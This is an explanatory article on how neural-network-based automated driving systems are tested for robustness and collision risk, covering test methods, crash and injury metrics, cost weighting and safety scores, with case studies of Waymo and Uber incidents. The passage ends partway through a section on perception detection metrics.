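# How self-driving systems built on neural networks are tested for robustness and collision risk

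## What is being tested, and why ordinary tests fall short

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped district of a city, without a human driver. Driverless taxis are the best-known use. Much of the software consists of neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. Nobody can tell by inspecting such a network what it will do on an unfamiliar street, so testers have to run it and observe. They most need to know how often the vehicle will collide with something and how much harm the collisions will do. Both are hard to measure because collisions are rare and range from a scraped bumper to a death.

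### From sensors to brakes

A traditional self-driving system works in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) scan the surroundings. Perception software uses their data to identify objects and their positions and speeds, and it includes a tracker that follows each object from one moment to the next. Prediction software estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. The planner chooses a path and speed for the ego vehicle (the vehicle under test), and control software converts the plan into steering, motor and brake commands.

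An end-to-end model replaces several of these links with one network, which engineers train as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or controls. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute the approach's appeal to weaknesses in how separate modules connect. Engineers tune a perception module to detect objects well, which is only weakly related to planning well, and the planner never receives the information that module leaves out. The earliest end-to-end models turned a camera image straight into a steering angle. Many current ones keep recognisable internal structure, such as a bird's-eye map or a list of lanes and vehicles, but all of it is trained to serve the final plan. This joint training makes a failure harder to trace to one part. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as relying on the car's current speed and neglecting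 the camera.

### One pedestrian, followed through the chain

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 17 mph (7.6 metres per second) when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, 6 metres ahead. The speed at which the car reaches her follows from school physics:

$$v_{\text{hit}}^2 = v^2 - 2a\,(d - v\tau)$$

Here *v* is the speed before braking, *d* the distance at which she appears, *a* the deceleration, and *τ* the delay between her first becoming visible and the brakes taking hold. A negative result means the car stops before reaching her. With firm braking of 7 metres per second squared and a delay of a quarter of a second, the car is barely rolling when it reaches her. With a delay of half a second, it hits her at about 12 mph.

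While the van hides her, better perception won't help, but the planner can still slow the car when there is a van at the kerb or children on the pavement. With the same half-second delay, a car that had been doing 25 mph would hit her at about 24 mph, while one that had been doing 12 mph would stop more than a metre short.

Then her shoulder and one foot appear beside the bumper. The detector may miss her in the first camera frame and catch her in the next. At ten frames a second, that miss delays detection by a tenth of a second, during which the car travels three quarters of a metre. Radar or lidar may detect what the camera missed. Engineers cannot simply make the perception system more sensitive, because false alarms also do harm. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes whiplash and sprains among the two companies' test drivers after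 hard braking and sudden manoeuvres. Zoox drivers reported braking for road debris that did not exist.

Once the system has detected the pedestrian, it has to predict whether she is crossing or waiting at the kerb. A wrong prediction need not cause a collision if the planner slows for anything uncertain near its path, but if the planner waits for a firm prediction, the car may brake too late to avoid her.

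A similar scene occurred in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how a driverless Waymo struck a nine-year-old who had hurried into the road between two stopped vehicles. She reported minor injuries. The car had been travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. These findings are preliminary, and the board has not determined a cause.

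According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact, whereas an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph by Waymo's model. That comparison starts from the moment of danger, so it leaves open whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph there. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The investigation by the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), therefore goes beyond detection to how the vehicle is meant to behave around schools at drop-off time, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026).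 Even if perception worked well, the planner may have erred several seconds earlier.

An older crash shows how an error can grow. In March 2018 a test vehicle running Uber's developmental driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, a crash the NTSB examined in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, Fortune (2019) reported, and the system first classified her as a vehicle. It then kept changing the label. According to *Blind Spot*, a summary of the investigation, each change reset the tracker, so the system never built up a record of her moving towards the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to swerve around her, treating her as stationary. At 1.2 seconds it identified her as a bicycle moving into its path, too late to brake safely, as WNYC's *Feds Say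 Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* recounts. The label changes might have lowered a classification test score by only a point or two, but here they deprived the system of the information it most needed, her direction of travel.

### Open loop, closed loop and the base distribution

Robustness is a driving system's ability to keep driving safely when it encounters unusual inputs, conditions or behavior from other road users. How much a test can reveal about robustness depends on whether the system's actions affect what happens next in the test.

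An open-loop test runs the system on recorded data, so the system's outputs do not change what happens next. A tester can use a recording of the van scene to check whether the planner would have braked, but the next frame shows the view from the original driver's car whatever the planner chose. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change the scene it sees next. If the car brakes, the next image shows the view from further back, and the pedestrian may stop or run. A complete closed-loop simulated drive is called a rollout. Guan and colleagues point out that open-loop scores cannot measure how well a system recovers from its own mistakes, so the two kinds of test can rank the same systems differently.

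A count of collisions in rollouts still needs something to refer to. If a tester fills the simulator with vans and reckless pedestrians, one crash in a hundred rollouts gives no hint of the risk on a real street. The base distribution supplies the reference. It is the probability model of ordinary traffic and conditions under which the collision probability is defined: how often people step out from behind vans, how fast, in what light, and how other drivers respond. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, write the quantity of interest as

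$$p_\gamma = P_0\big(f(X) \le \gamma\big)$$

where *P*₀ is the base distribution, *X* one draw of conditions and behaviour from it, *f* a safety score that falls as a rollout comes closer to a collision, and *γ* the threshold that counts as dangerous. They built their *P*₀ from US government recordings of highway traffic, by training networks to imitate the human drivers in them. Highway recordings give no basis for estimating how often a child runs out between parked cars, so a probability computed this way holds for highways like the recorded ones and for nothing else.

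### Average accuracy

Developers usually test a neural network by measuring its accuracy on a held-out test set, examples they kept out of training. This is enough for most machine learning, but in driving, the average hides failures in the cases that matter.

Waymo's record with school buses shows that a very high success rate may not be enough. The company's safety chief said, in a statement quoted by Blad, that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. Even 2,000 a week would make 40,000 over twenty school weeks. School districts in Austin and Atlanta had recorded 32 illegal passes of stopped buses between them. Other districts may have missed some, but on these figures the cars behaved correctly more than 99.9% of the time. That would be an excellent test score, yet both districts asked the company to stay off the roads at school hours. In November 2026 NHTSA opened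 a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, a secondary source, adds that most of the reported incidents came after the date on which Waymo said its software fix was fully in place.

Averages also ignore how errors bunch together. A detector that finds pedestrians in 99.9% of frames gets the same test score whether its misses fall singly and at random or come five in a row whenever somebody emerges half hidden. In the van scene, a single miss delays the car's response by a tenth of a second, while five in a row delay it by the half-second that turns a near stop into a 12 mph impact. Scores for whole driving models have the same weakness. Guan and colleagues cite Fail2Drive, a benchmark that pairs familiar scenes with altered versions,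 on which strong models degraded sharply in ways that their overall driving score did not show. A larger test set helps only partly, because the rarest failures take enormous numbers of miles or runs to appear even once.

### Small changes to the pixels

Another familiar test checks whether small changes to an image alter the network's output. The tester considers every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount *ε*, a set called a ball. The network passes if its output stays the same, or nearly so, throughout the ball. This requirement makes sense for a photograph of a cat, because faint noise does not change which animal the photograph shows.

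Requiring a network to give the same output for nearly identical images can be wrong on a street. Take two frames of the van scene at dusk, one from just before the pedestrian appears and one from just after, when a dark sleeve shows against the dark van. The frames differ only slightly, in a few dozen pixels, but the right output has changed from driving on to braking. A planner that chose to drive on throughout a ball of similar images containing both frames would pass the test and fail to brake.

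Fog, by contrast, alters nearly every pixel by a lot but leaves the shape of the road unchanged, so the correct steering hardly changes, although the correct speed does. Enlarging the ball to include fog or darkness does not solve this problem. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) argue in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that such a ball also includes images no camera could produce, so a result about it has little bearing on weather. Pixel tests are useful for catching networks that react to meaningless noise, but they give no evidence that a network reacts when it should.

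### Formal proof

Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a system behaves correctly on every input in a set, including inputs nobody has tested. The proof requires a precise statement of what the system must do, which is hard to write for driving. O'Kelly and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming up behind it. Whether that is correct depends on who else was at risk and which exceptions the rule-writer thought of. The statement also can't require that a car never crash, because other drivers can always hit it.

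It is also hard to write safety rules for a network that processes images. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the example of a rule that the network always predicts a right turn "if the input image indicates" one. Testing this rule requires a definition of which images indicate a right turn, but engineers use a neural network for this task because they could not write that definition themselves.

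Where the requirement is narrow enough, proof can do a lot. Ghalan and colleagues trained four small networks to steer on two simulated roads. At each of many points along a road they took one clear image and one in fog, at night or in low sun, from the same camera position, and blended the two:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{cond}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

They then used bound propagation to pass the whole range of *s* through the network's layers and get an interval that the steering cannot leave. On the urban road, this covered 133 positions in a few minutes. Trying just ten strengths at each position, in every combination, would have taken 10¹³³ runs. For a network trained only on clear images, the average steering error in full low sun was 0.37 times the tolerable amount, so a test at that rendered condition alone would have passed it, but at strength 0.60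 the average error reached 1.87 times the tolerable amount.

That network left its lane on every low-sun lap, but the weakness at 0.60 cannot explain why, because the laps used the full-strength condition, where the calculated error was tolerable. Ghalan and colleagues leave driving tests at the intermediate strengths to future work.

The set-up is also much simpler than a robotaxi. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs (simple switching units) and controlled only the steering, while a separate controller held the speed at 20 mph. Requiring the output to stay the same in fog is sound for steering, because fog does not change the shape of the road. But a planner that also set the speed should slow down in fog, so a proof that its output never changed would show that it was faulty.

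The Stanford AI Lab, in an overview of safety-testing methods, concludes that proofs which depend on a network's inner workings do not scale to networks of the size that vehicles use. That overview is some years old, but Guan and colleagues still describe formal verification of end-to-end driving as much less developed than benchmark testing. Păsăreanu (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, avoids the size problem by replacing the perception network with a compact statistical summary of its measured performance, so the guarantee is only as good as the data behind the summary. Burgio, Ferrando and Villani (2024), in *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving*, point out that vehicles combine parts from competing companies that may not disclose how those parts work. Methods that need a network's weights cannot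 be used when a company withholds them.

### Parts that pass alone and fail together

Testing each part thoroughly does not avoid these problems, because every part can pass while the whole system fails. In the van example, a detector that takes 0.2 seconds to confirm an object may well meet its specification. The same is true of a tracker that takes another 0.2 seconds to measure motion, and brakes that take 0.1 seconds to engage. Together, these delays total half a second, and the car hits the pedestrian at 12 mph with every component inside its limits.

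Multiplying the failure rates of individual parts is also an unreliable way to estimate risk. Two parts that each fail once in a thousand times fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. They may not be, because heavy rain blurs the camera and lengthens the braking distance at the same time.

O'Kelly and colleagues argue that testing subcomponents separately is insufficient because many flaws in complex systems occur at poorly specified interfaces. The Tempe crash is an example. The tracker discarded an object's history whenever its label changed, which would have been harmless if the classifier's labels had been stable, but they were not. The interface can also be between the car and a person. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped correctly for a school bus and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly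 answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Nobody was hit. The car would have passed a test of whether it stops for school buses.

The tester therefore begins by defining what counts as a failure and how serious each kind of collision is, because every later measurement depends on these definitions. The next step is to test the individual parts, especially perception, and then run closed-loop tests of the whole system. For tests in simulation, the Stanford AI Lab distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating the probability of failure. Searching for failures usually comes before estimating their probability, since rollouts drawn at random from ordinary traffic would contain hardly any collisions to learn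 from. The tester then checks the estimate against crashes on real roads, and someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to let the vehicle drive.

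## Defining a collision and putting a cost on it

Before anyone can count collisions, somebody has to decide which events qualify. The broadest choice is any contact at all. US rules come close to it: an NHTSA standing order obliges operators of automated vehicles to report any physical contact that leads, or allegedly leads, to property damage, injury or death. This leaves a company little room to argue a crash out of the record, but it also fills the record with scrapes. In the safety data that Waymo publishes, which run to June 2026, 41% of reported collisions changed neither vehicle's velocity by as much as 1 mph. (That share leaves out collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.)

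Human drivers seldom report scrapes, so there is no good human figure to compare with a count of every contact involving an automated fleet. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023), published by NHTSA, estimates that about 60% of US crashes with only property damage, and 32% of those with injuries, are never reported to the police.

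Counting contacts also misses harm that happens without contact. The count would leave out the robotaxi test drivers who suffered whiplash under hard braking. It would also leave out a car that stops suddenly and makes two others collide behind it, if neither touches it. Waymo excludes untouched vehicles from its comparison with human drivers because police records exclude them too.

One remedy for the scrapes is to count only contacts above a set delta-v, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the crash. If two vehicles lock together, conservation of momentum gives the change for the first of them:

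$$\Delta v_1 = \frac{m_2}{m_1 + m_2}\, v_c$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *v*_c is the closing speed. A car that runs into a stationary car of equal weight at 30 mph has a delta-v of 15 mph, and so does the car it hits. Against a concrete wall, which barely moves, the delta-v is the full 30 mph. Belted occupants go through roughly the same change as their vehicle, so delta-v predicts their injuries better than the speedometer reading does.

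A delta-v threshold fails badly for people outside the vehicle. When a two-tonne car strikes a 30-kilogram child at 6 mph, the car slows by less than a tenth of a mile per hour. A 1 mph threshold on vehicles would therefore exclude a collision like the one in Santa Monica. Any such threshold needs an exception for pedestrians and cyclists.

A tester can also count only collisions that injure someone. This is closer to what people care about, but the count then depends partly on who was in the car, because the same crash can injure a passenger in a full robotaxi and no one in an empty one. Waymo therefore also counts crashes in which an airbag fires, since its vehicles' airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard. Its most severe category, "serious injury or worse", includes deaths because a system whose crashes were nearly all fatal would otherwise have a low serious-injury rate. Stricter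 definitions leave fewer events to count. Waymo's published rates imply about three crashes in the most severe category in 271 million miles.

Researchers working in simulation define collisions differently. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) counts any collision with a wall on a simulated track. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) counts a crash if the ego vehicle comes within 2 metres of the car ahead, measured from the camera behind the ego vehicle's windscreen. All of these definitions are reasonable, but failure probabilities based on different definitions can't be compared.

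### Whether to count fault

There is a good case for counting only collisions the ego vehicle caused. If a drunk driver hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light, no change to the software would have helped. Counting many such crashes makes it harder to see whether a new version of the software drives better than the old one.

It is hard to decide who caused a crash. O'Kelly and colleagues reject ruling out blameless crashes in advance, because the list of exceptions grows with every combination of circumstances and assigning fault remains subjective. If a robotaxi brakes hard for a paper bag and the car behind runs into it, the law will often blame the driver behind, even though a better perception system would have prevented the crash. Front-to-rear crashes account for 88 of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes. Those 88 include both crashes in which the Waymo ran into another vehicle and crashes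 in which another vehicle ran into it. Excluding crashes in which the Waymo was not judged at fault would remove many of the second kind, including any that the Waymo provoked.

Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, and describes fault as a legal determination. Liability insurance claims are a partial substitute for that determination, because claims adjusters have already judged who should pay. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that found its cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers. But claims take time to settle, and they reflect legal standards of fault.

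For testing, it is more useful to know whether a collision was avoidable than who was to blame. Waymo compares its system's responses with those of a simulated driver who is unimpaired and watching the conflict. If that driver would have avoided the collision, something in the system needs fixing, whoever was legally at fault. It is sensible to count every collision and label each one for fault and avoidability, so that readers can choose which ones to include.

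### From impact to injury

Doctors and crash investigators grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). A person with several injuries gets the grade of the worst one, called the maximum AIS or MAIS. The scale mainly reflects the immediate threat to life. Blincoe and colleagues warn that some low-grade injuries, such as those to the legs and feet, can have serious and expensive long-term effects.

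Police officers use a cruder scale called KABCO, which runs from K (killed) through A (incapacitating injury) down to O (property damage only). Analysts use tables to convert KABCO ratings to MAIS, which makes many published injury counts partly statistical estimates.

An injury-risk curve gives the probability that an impact at a given speed causes an injury of some grade or worse on the injury scale. Researchers fit the curve to crashes for which they know both the speed and the injuries. *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (Tefft, 2011) uses US crashes from the 1990s to estimate these risks for pedestrians. It estimates the average risk of severe injury (AIS 4 or above) at 10% for an impact at 16 mph, 25% at 23 mph and 50% at 31 mph. The estimated risk of death is 10% at 23 mph and 50% at 42 mph.

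In the van example, the car doing 17 mph hits the pedestrian at about 12 mph, and the car doing 25 mph hits her at about 24 mph. Each would count as one pedestrian collision. On Tefft's curve, though, the risk of severe injury is below 10% for the slower car and more than 25% for the faster one, which also has about a 10% chance of killing her.

People inside a car are much better protected. An old rule of thumb from Joksch (1993) puts a driver's risk of death at

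$$P(\text{death}) \approx \left(\frac{\Delta v}{71\ \text{mph}}\right)^4$$

which gives about 3% at a delta-v of 30 mph and 10% at 40 mph. Richards (2010), in *Relationship between Speed and Risk of Fatal Injury*, also found about 3% at 30 mph for British drivers in frontal impacts, but about 25% when the impact came from the side, where there is little structure to crush. A single curve for "car occupants" therefore hides the direction of the blow. It hides age as well: Tefft found that a 70-year-old hit at 25 mph faced about the same risk as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph.

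Carmakers often sort the same information into classes. ISO 26262, the international standard for dangerous malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics, has four severity classes. S0 means no injuries, S1 light to moderate injuries, S2 severe injuries that the victim will probably survive, and S3 life-threatening or fatal injuries. The standard's guidance suggests that each class begins at a 10% chance of an injury of at least a given level, which is AIS 1 for S1, AIS 3 for S2 and AIS 5 for S3. By Tefft's figures, a collision with a pedestrian reaches S2 by about 16 mph and S3 by about 23 mph.

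Engineers combine the severity class with how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it to decide how rigorous the development must be. The classes are adequate for deciding how carefully to build a braking circuit, but too coarse for comparing two driving systems, because S3 covers everything from a one in ten chance of death to near certainty.

### Pricing the outcomes

Testers need a common unit to combine vehicle damage with injuries, and they usually use money. Blincoe and colleagues give average US costs at each severity level in 2019 dollars. These include both economic cost and an estimate of lost quality of life. Economic cost covers medical care, lost work, property damage, legal and insurance costs, and the congestion a crash causes.

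| Outcome | Economic cost | Lost quality of life | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Damaged vehicle, nobody hurt | $5,251 | – | $5,251 |
| Uninjured person in an injury crash (MAIS 0) | $3,252 | – | $3,252 |
| Minor injury (MAIS 1) | $19,344 | $41,112 | $60,456 |
| Moderate (MAIS 2) | $71,419 | $402,341 | $473,760 |
| Serious (MAIS 3) | $280,726 | $1,763,881 | $2,044,607 |
| Severe (MAIS 4) | $675,727 | $2,938,008 | $3,613,735 |
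| Critical (MAIS 5) | $979,328 | $5,068,923 | $6,048,251 |
| Death | $1,606,644 | $9,651,851 | $11,258,495 |

The first row gives the cost per vehicle and the other rows give the cost per person, so a crash that kills one person and injures two costs more than the figure in the bottom row. All the figures are averages, and individual cases can cost three or more times as much.

No newer edition seems to have replaced the study, and *Fatality Facts 2024*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), still treats it as the government's latest estimate. But one of its main inputs, the value of a statistical life used to price a death, has risen from $10.9 million for 2019 to $14.2 million in U.S. Department of Transportation analyses with a 2025 base year. For trucks and buses, *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), gives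 newer figures, including an average of $15.2 million per fatal crash in 2023 dollars.

The prices for non-fatal injuries are less settled than the table suggests. FMCSA values the lost quality of life in a serious injury (MAIS 3) at 10.5% of a statistical life, while the figure from Blincoe and colleagues works out at about 16%. For a system whose crashes mostly cause serious injuries, using the second federal method instead of the first would raise the estimated cost of lost quality of life by about half.

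With prices in hand, the expected collision cost per mile is

$$C = \sum_k p_k\, h_k, \qquad h_k = \sum_s P(s \mid k)\, c_s$$

Here *p*ₖ is the expected number of collisions of kind *k* per mile, *h*ₖ is the average harm of one such collision, *P*(*s* | *k*) is the expected number of people or vehicles with outcome *s*, and *c*ₛ is the cost of that outcome. The injury-risk curves give *P*(*s* | *k*), and the table gives *c*ₛ.

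Suppose system A has ten collisions per million miles, all with a delta-v of 1 mph. System B has one collision every two million miles, a frontal impact with a delta-v of 30 mph and one person aboard. Judged only by the number of collisions per mile, B is twenty times better.

Blincoe and colleagues give an average of $2,724 per vehicle for damage nobody reported to the police. Each of A's contacts involves two vehicles, so it costs $5,448 on this estimate, which is surely too much for a scratch. A's cost is then about $54,000 per million miles. If we count only the 3% risk of death for B, ignoring lesser injuries and the wrecked car, each impact costs 0.03 × $11.26 million, or about $338,000, as much as 62 of A's contacts. B has half an impact per million miles, which costs $169,000. That is about three times A's cost, even though both assumptions favour B.

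The Department of Transportation recommends repeating such calculations with the value of a statistical life 40% higher and 40% lower. At the low end, B still costs nearly twice as much as A, so the ranking does not change. If the ranking flipped within that range, the choice between the systems would depend on an ethical judgement, and the tester should report that.

### A tolerable rate from a cost ratio

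The same reasoning can turn a judgement about value into a target. Let each mile without an accident bring a benefit *b*, and let an accident cost *K*. Driving is worthwhile on average if the benefit exceeds the expected loss:

$$b - pK > 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p < \frac{b}{K}$$

Uesato and colleagues imagine a company that decides one at-fault accident cancels out the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. If *K* is the harm from an accident and *b* is the benefit of a faultless mile, then *K* = 10⁸*b*, and the break-even rate is 10⁻⁸ per mile, or one accident per 100 million miles. If the car's accident rate is higher than that, the company is better off keeping it off the road.

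The ratio is an illustration, but if the accident is a death, which the cost table puts at $11.26 million, it implies a benefit of about 11 cents per mile. At that benefit, the tolerable rate for other collisions would be one of B's frontal impacts every 3 million miles, or one of A's scrapes every 48,000 miles. So a tolerable "accident rate" makes little sense unless we specify the kind of accident.

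The calculation also compares driving with not driving. If the passenger would otherwise have ridden in a human-driven car, the collisions avoided are also a benefit. Blincoe and colleagues put the total harm from US crashes in 2019 at $1.37 trillion, including lost quality of life. Their death count and death rate imply about 3.3 trillion miles of driving, so human drivers caused roughly 42 cents of harm per mile. An automated car whose collisions cost 20 cents a mile would fail the company's test, which counts 11 cents of benefit, but would still reduce harm if it replaced a human-driven car. The right baseline depends on whether the car replaces existing trips or creates new ones.

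### Objections to pricing and averaging

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from what people pay for safer products, or the extra wage they accept for dangerous work. If 100,000 people would each pay $109 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10.9 million to prevent one expected death among them. Many people find it offensive to put a price on a death. The usual reply is that a statistical life is not any particular person's life.

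Even with this explanation, the number remains imprecise. Estimates run from a few million dollars to more than $30 million, and Blincoe and colleagues acknowledge far more uncertainty about quality of life than about economic costs. What people pay for safety also depends on what they can afford. But refusing to set prices doesn't avoid the problem, because a plain collision count gives a scratch and a death the same weight. A better answer to the objection is to publish the counts at each severity beside the total, so that readers can apply their own weights.

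Total crash harm can fall while the risk to some people rises. In the costs reported by Blincoe and colleagues, pedestrian injuries account for about 7% of all crash harm. A new system could double that harm, and a fall of only about 8% in everything else would leave the total unchanged. Unlike the passengers, the pedestrians neither chose the ride nor benefit from it. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving held in 2017 that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

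Defenders of the average have a decent argument for using total harm as one measure, though not as the only one. They can reply that cars already impose risks on pedestrians who never agreed to them, and that minimising the total protects people whom nobody can name in advance. A tester can minimise the total on condition that no group ends up worse off than it is with human drivers, and Waymo does report injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists separately. This condition is hard to check for small groups because they have fewer crashes, and if road users are divided into enough groups, some group will look worse by chance.

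### Scores for rollouts without a collision

Most rollouts end without a collision, so recording only whether one happened discards nearly all the information in them. Testers can keep some of it by using one of several safety scores. The choice of score also affects how quickly a search finds failures (see the later sections on sampling).

Time to collision (TTC) is the most common. It is the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present motion. For one car following another,

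$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_{\text{ego}} - v_{\text{lead}}} \qquad \text{when } v_{\text{ego}} > v_{\text{lead}}$$

with *d* the gap between them. If the ego vehicle does 15 metres per second (34 mph), the car ahead does 10, and the gap is 20 metres, the TTC is 20 / 5 = 4 seconds. O'Kelly and colleagues score a whole rollout by the lowest TTC to any other road user along the way. The event whose probability they estimate is therefore a TTC below some threshold, which is a collision only if the threshold is zero.

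The weakness of TTC is its assumption that both vehicles keep their present motion. Innes and Ramamoorthy start their braking test with two cars 15 metres apart, which can both be travelling at 70 km/h (43 mph). At equal speeds the gap never closes, so the TTC is infinite and the situation looks safe. Suppose the front car then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and the car behind brakes equally hard but a second later. Half a second after the front car starts braking, the TTC is 3.5 seconds, which still looks safe. The cars collide less than two seconds after that, at a closing speed of 18 mph. In a rollout where the front car didn't brake, the same tailgating would have received the best possible score.

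TTC can also overstate risk. Two cars approaching each other on a bend may be 1.5 seconds from colliding if both are assumed to travel straight, yet pass safely because each follows its lane. TTC doesn't measure severity either, so a car one second from a 2 mph bump gets the same value as a car one second from a 50 mph crash.

Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and another entering it. If a pedestrian clears the car's path and the car passes over the same spot 0.8 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. Anyone can measure it from video without predicting how the road users will move. However, a car that brakes hard and stops about 10 centimetres from the pedestrian does not produce a short post-encroachment time, even though it came closer to hitting her.

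Responsibility-sensitive safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, replaces the assumption of steady motion with a bad case. The car ahead brakes as hard as it can, and the ego vehicle keeps accelerating for its response time *ρ* before it brakes at some guaranteed minimum. The safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = v_e\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_e + a\rho)^2}{2b_e} - \frac{v_l^2}{2b_l}$$

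or zero if this is negative. Here *v*ₑ and *v*ₗ are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the car ahead, *a* is the ego vehicle's greatest acceleration during the response time, *b*ₑ its minimum braking, and *b*ₗ the hardest braking of the car ahead. Apply this to the two cars at 70 km/h with a response time of half a second, *a* = 2, *b*ₑ = 6 and *b*ₗ = 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is about 21 metres, so at 15 metres the ego vehicle is 6 metres too close, before anyone has braked.

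The method also has rules for side gaps and right of way. Together, all the rules define fault, so a car that follows them is never to blame. The objection from O'Kelly and colleagues also applies here, because somebody must still choose the constants. If the ego vehicle can only count on braking at 4 metres per second squared, perhaps because the road is wet, the safe gap grows to 39 metres. Nearly all city driving breaks the rule if the constants are cautious, but if they are generous, the safety guarantee depends on other drivers never braking harder than expected.

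All these scores concern distance and motion between road users. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for writing more general requirements about quantities that change over time. It has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", so a tester can require a car to stay stopped until a school bus folds in its stop arm. A breach of that rule, like the one in Austin, would never show up in a collision count or a TTC. The distance rule that Innes and Ramamoorthy use is

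$$\square_{[0,T]}\big(\lVert x_{\text{ego}} - x_{\text{other}} \rVert \ge 2\big)$$

where the square means "always", over the time from 0 to *T*, and the *x* terms are the two cars' positions in metres.

Each formula has a numerical margin, positive when the rollout satisfies it and negative when it does not. For an "always" rule, the classical margin is the lowest value at any moment:

$$r = \min_{0 \le t \le T}\big(d(t) - 2\big)$$

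A rollout in which the distance falls to 5 metres has a margin of 3, and one in which it falls to 1.5 metres has a margin of −0.5. Only the worst moment counts, so a car that dips to 1.5 metres for an instant scores the same as one that stays there for ten seconds. Innes and Ramamoorthy describe alternatives that also use the other moments, by averaging over the rollout or adding up smoothed values. When a rule combines a distance limit and a speed limit, the score is the smaller of a margin in metres and one in metres per second, so it depends on how the tester scales the two.

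The evidence so far that any of these scores can stand in for crashes is only partly encouraging. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation*, filmed intersections in Indiana and fitted a statistical distribution to the shortest post-encroachment times. They estimated crashes by extending the distribution to zero, where a near miss becomes a collision. The estimates showed a promising relation to police records, but with wide uncertainty. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Collision Risk Proactively from Naturalistic Driving Data at Scale*, trained a model on ordinary driving to recognise when a gap is unusually small for the circumstances. On more than two thousand recorded crashes and near-crashes, the model separated dangerous moments from safe ones well, with a median warning of 2.6 seconds.

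Recognising danger seconds ahead is easier than predicting a crash rate, and both studies are based on human driving. A human driver with a one-second TTC has often been looking elsewhere. An automated system may keep the same gap on purpose and react much faster than a human, or it may not have detected the car ahead at all. The same TTC can therefore correspond to quite different chances of a crash, so a tester who wants to estimate collisions from near misses needs to establish how the two are related for the system under test.

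## Weighting perception errors by their effect on driving

Perception is the easiest part of a driving system to test alone. People draw a box around every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian in recorded drives, and the tester compares those boxes with the detector's. It is harder to turn that comparison into a score that closely reflects collision risk.

### Precision, recall and average precision

A detector gives each box a confidence score, and the tester sets the minimum score (the threshold) for a box to count. Suppose a scene contains ten cars and the detector reports nine boxes, eight of which match a real car. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, here 8/9 or 89%. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, here 8/10 or 80%. A lower threshold might give fifteen boxes and nine matches, which raises recall to 90% but cuts precision to 60%. Average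 precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over the object classes.

The tester also needs a rule for when a box matches. One common rule divides the overlap of the two boxes by the total area or volume they cover, and requires a result of, say, 70%. The nuScenes dataset (1,000 labelled scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore) uses the distance between the boxes' centres. Its nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) also gives credit for accurate boxes:

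$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\text{mAP} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - \min(1, e_i)\big)\right]$$

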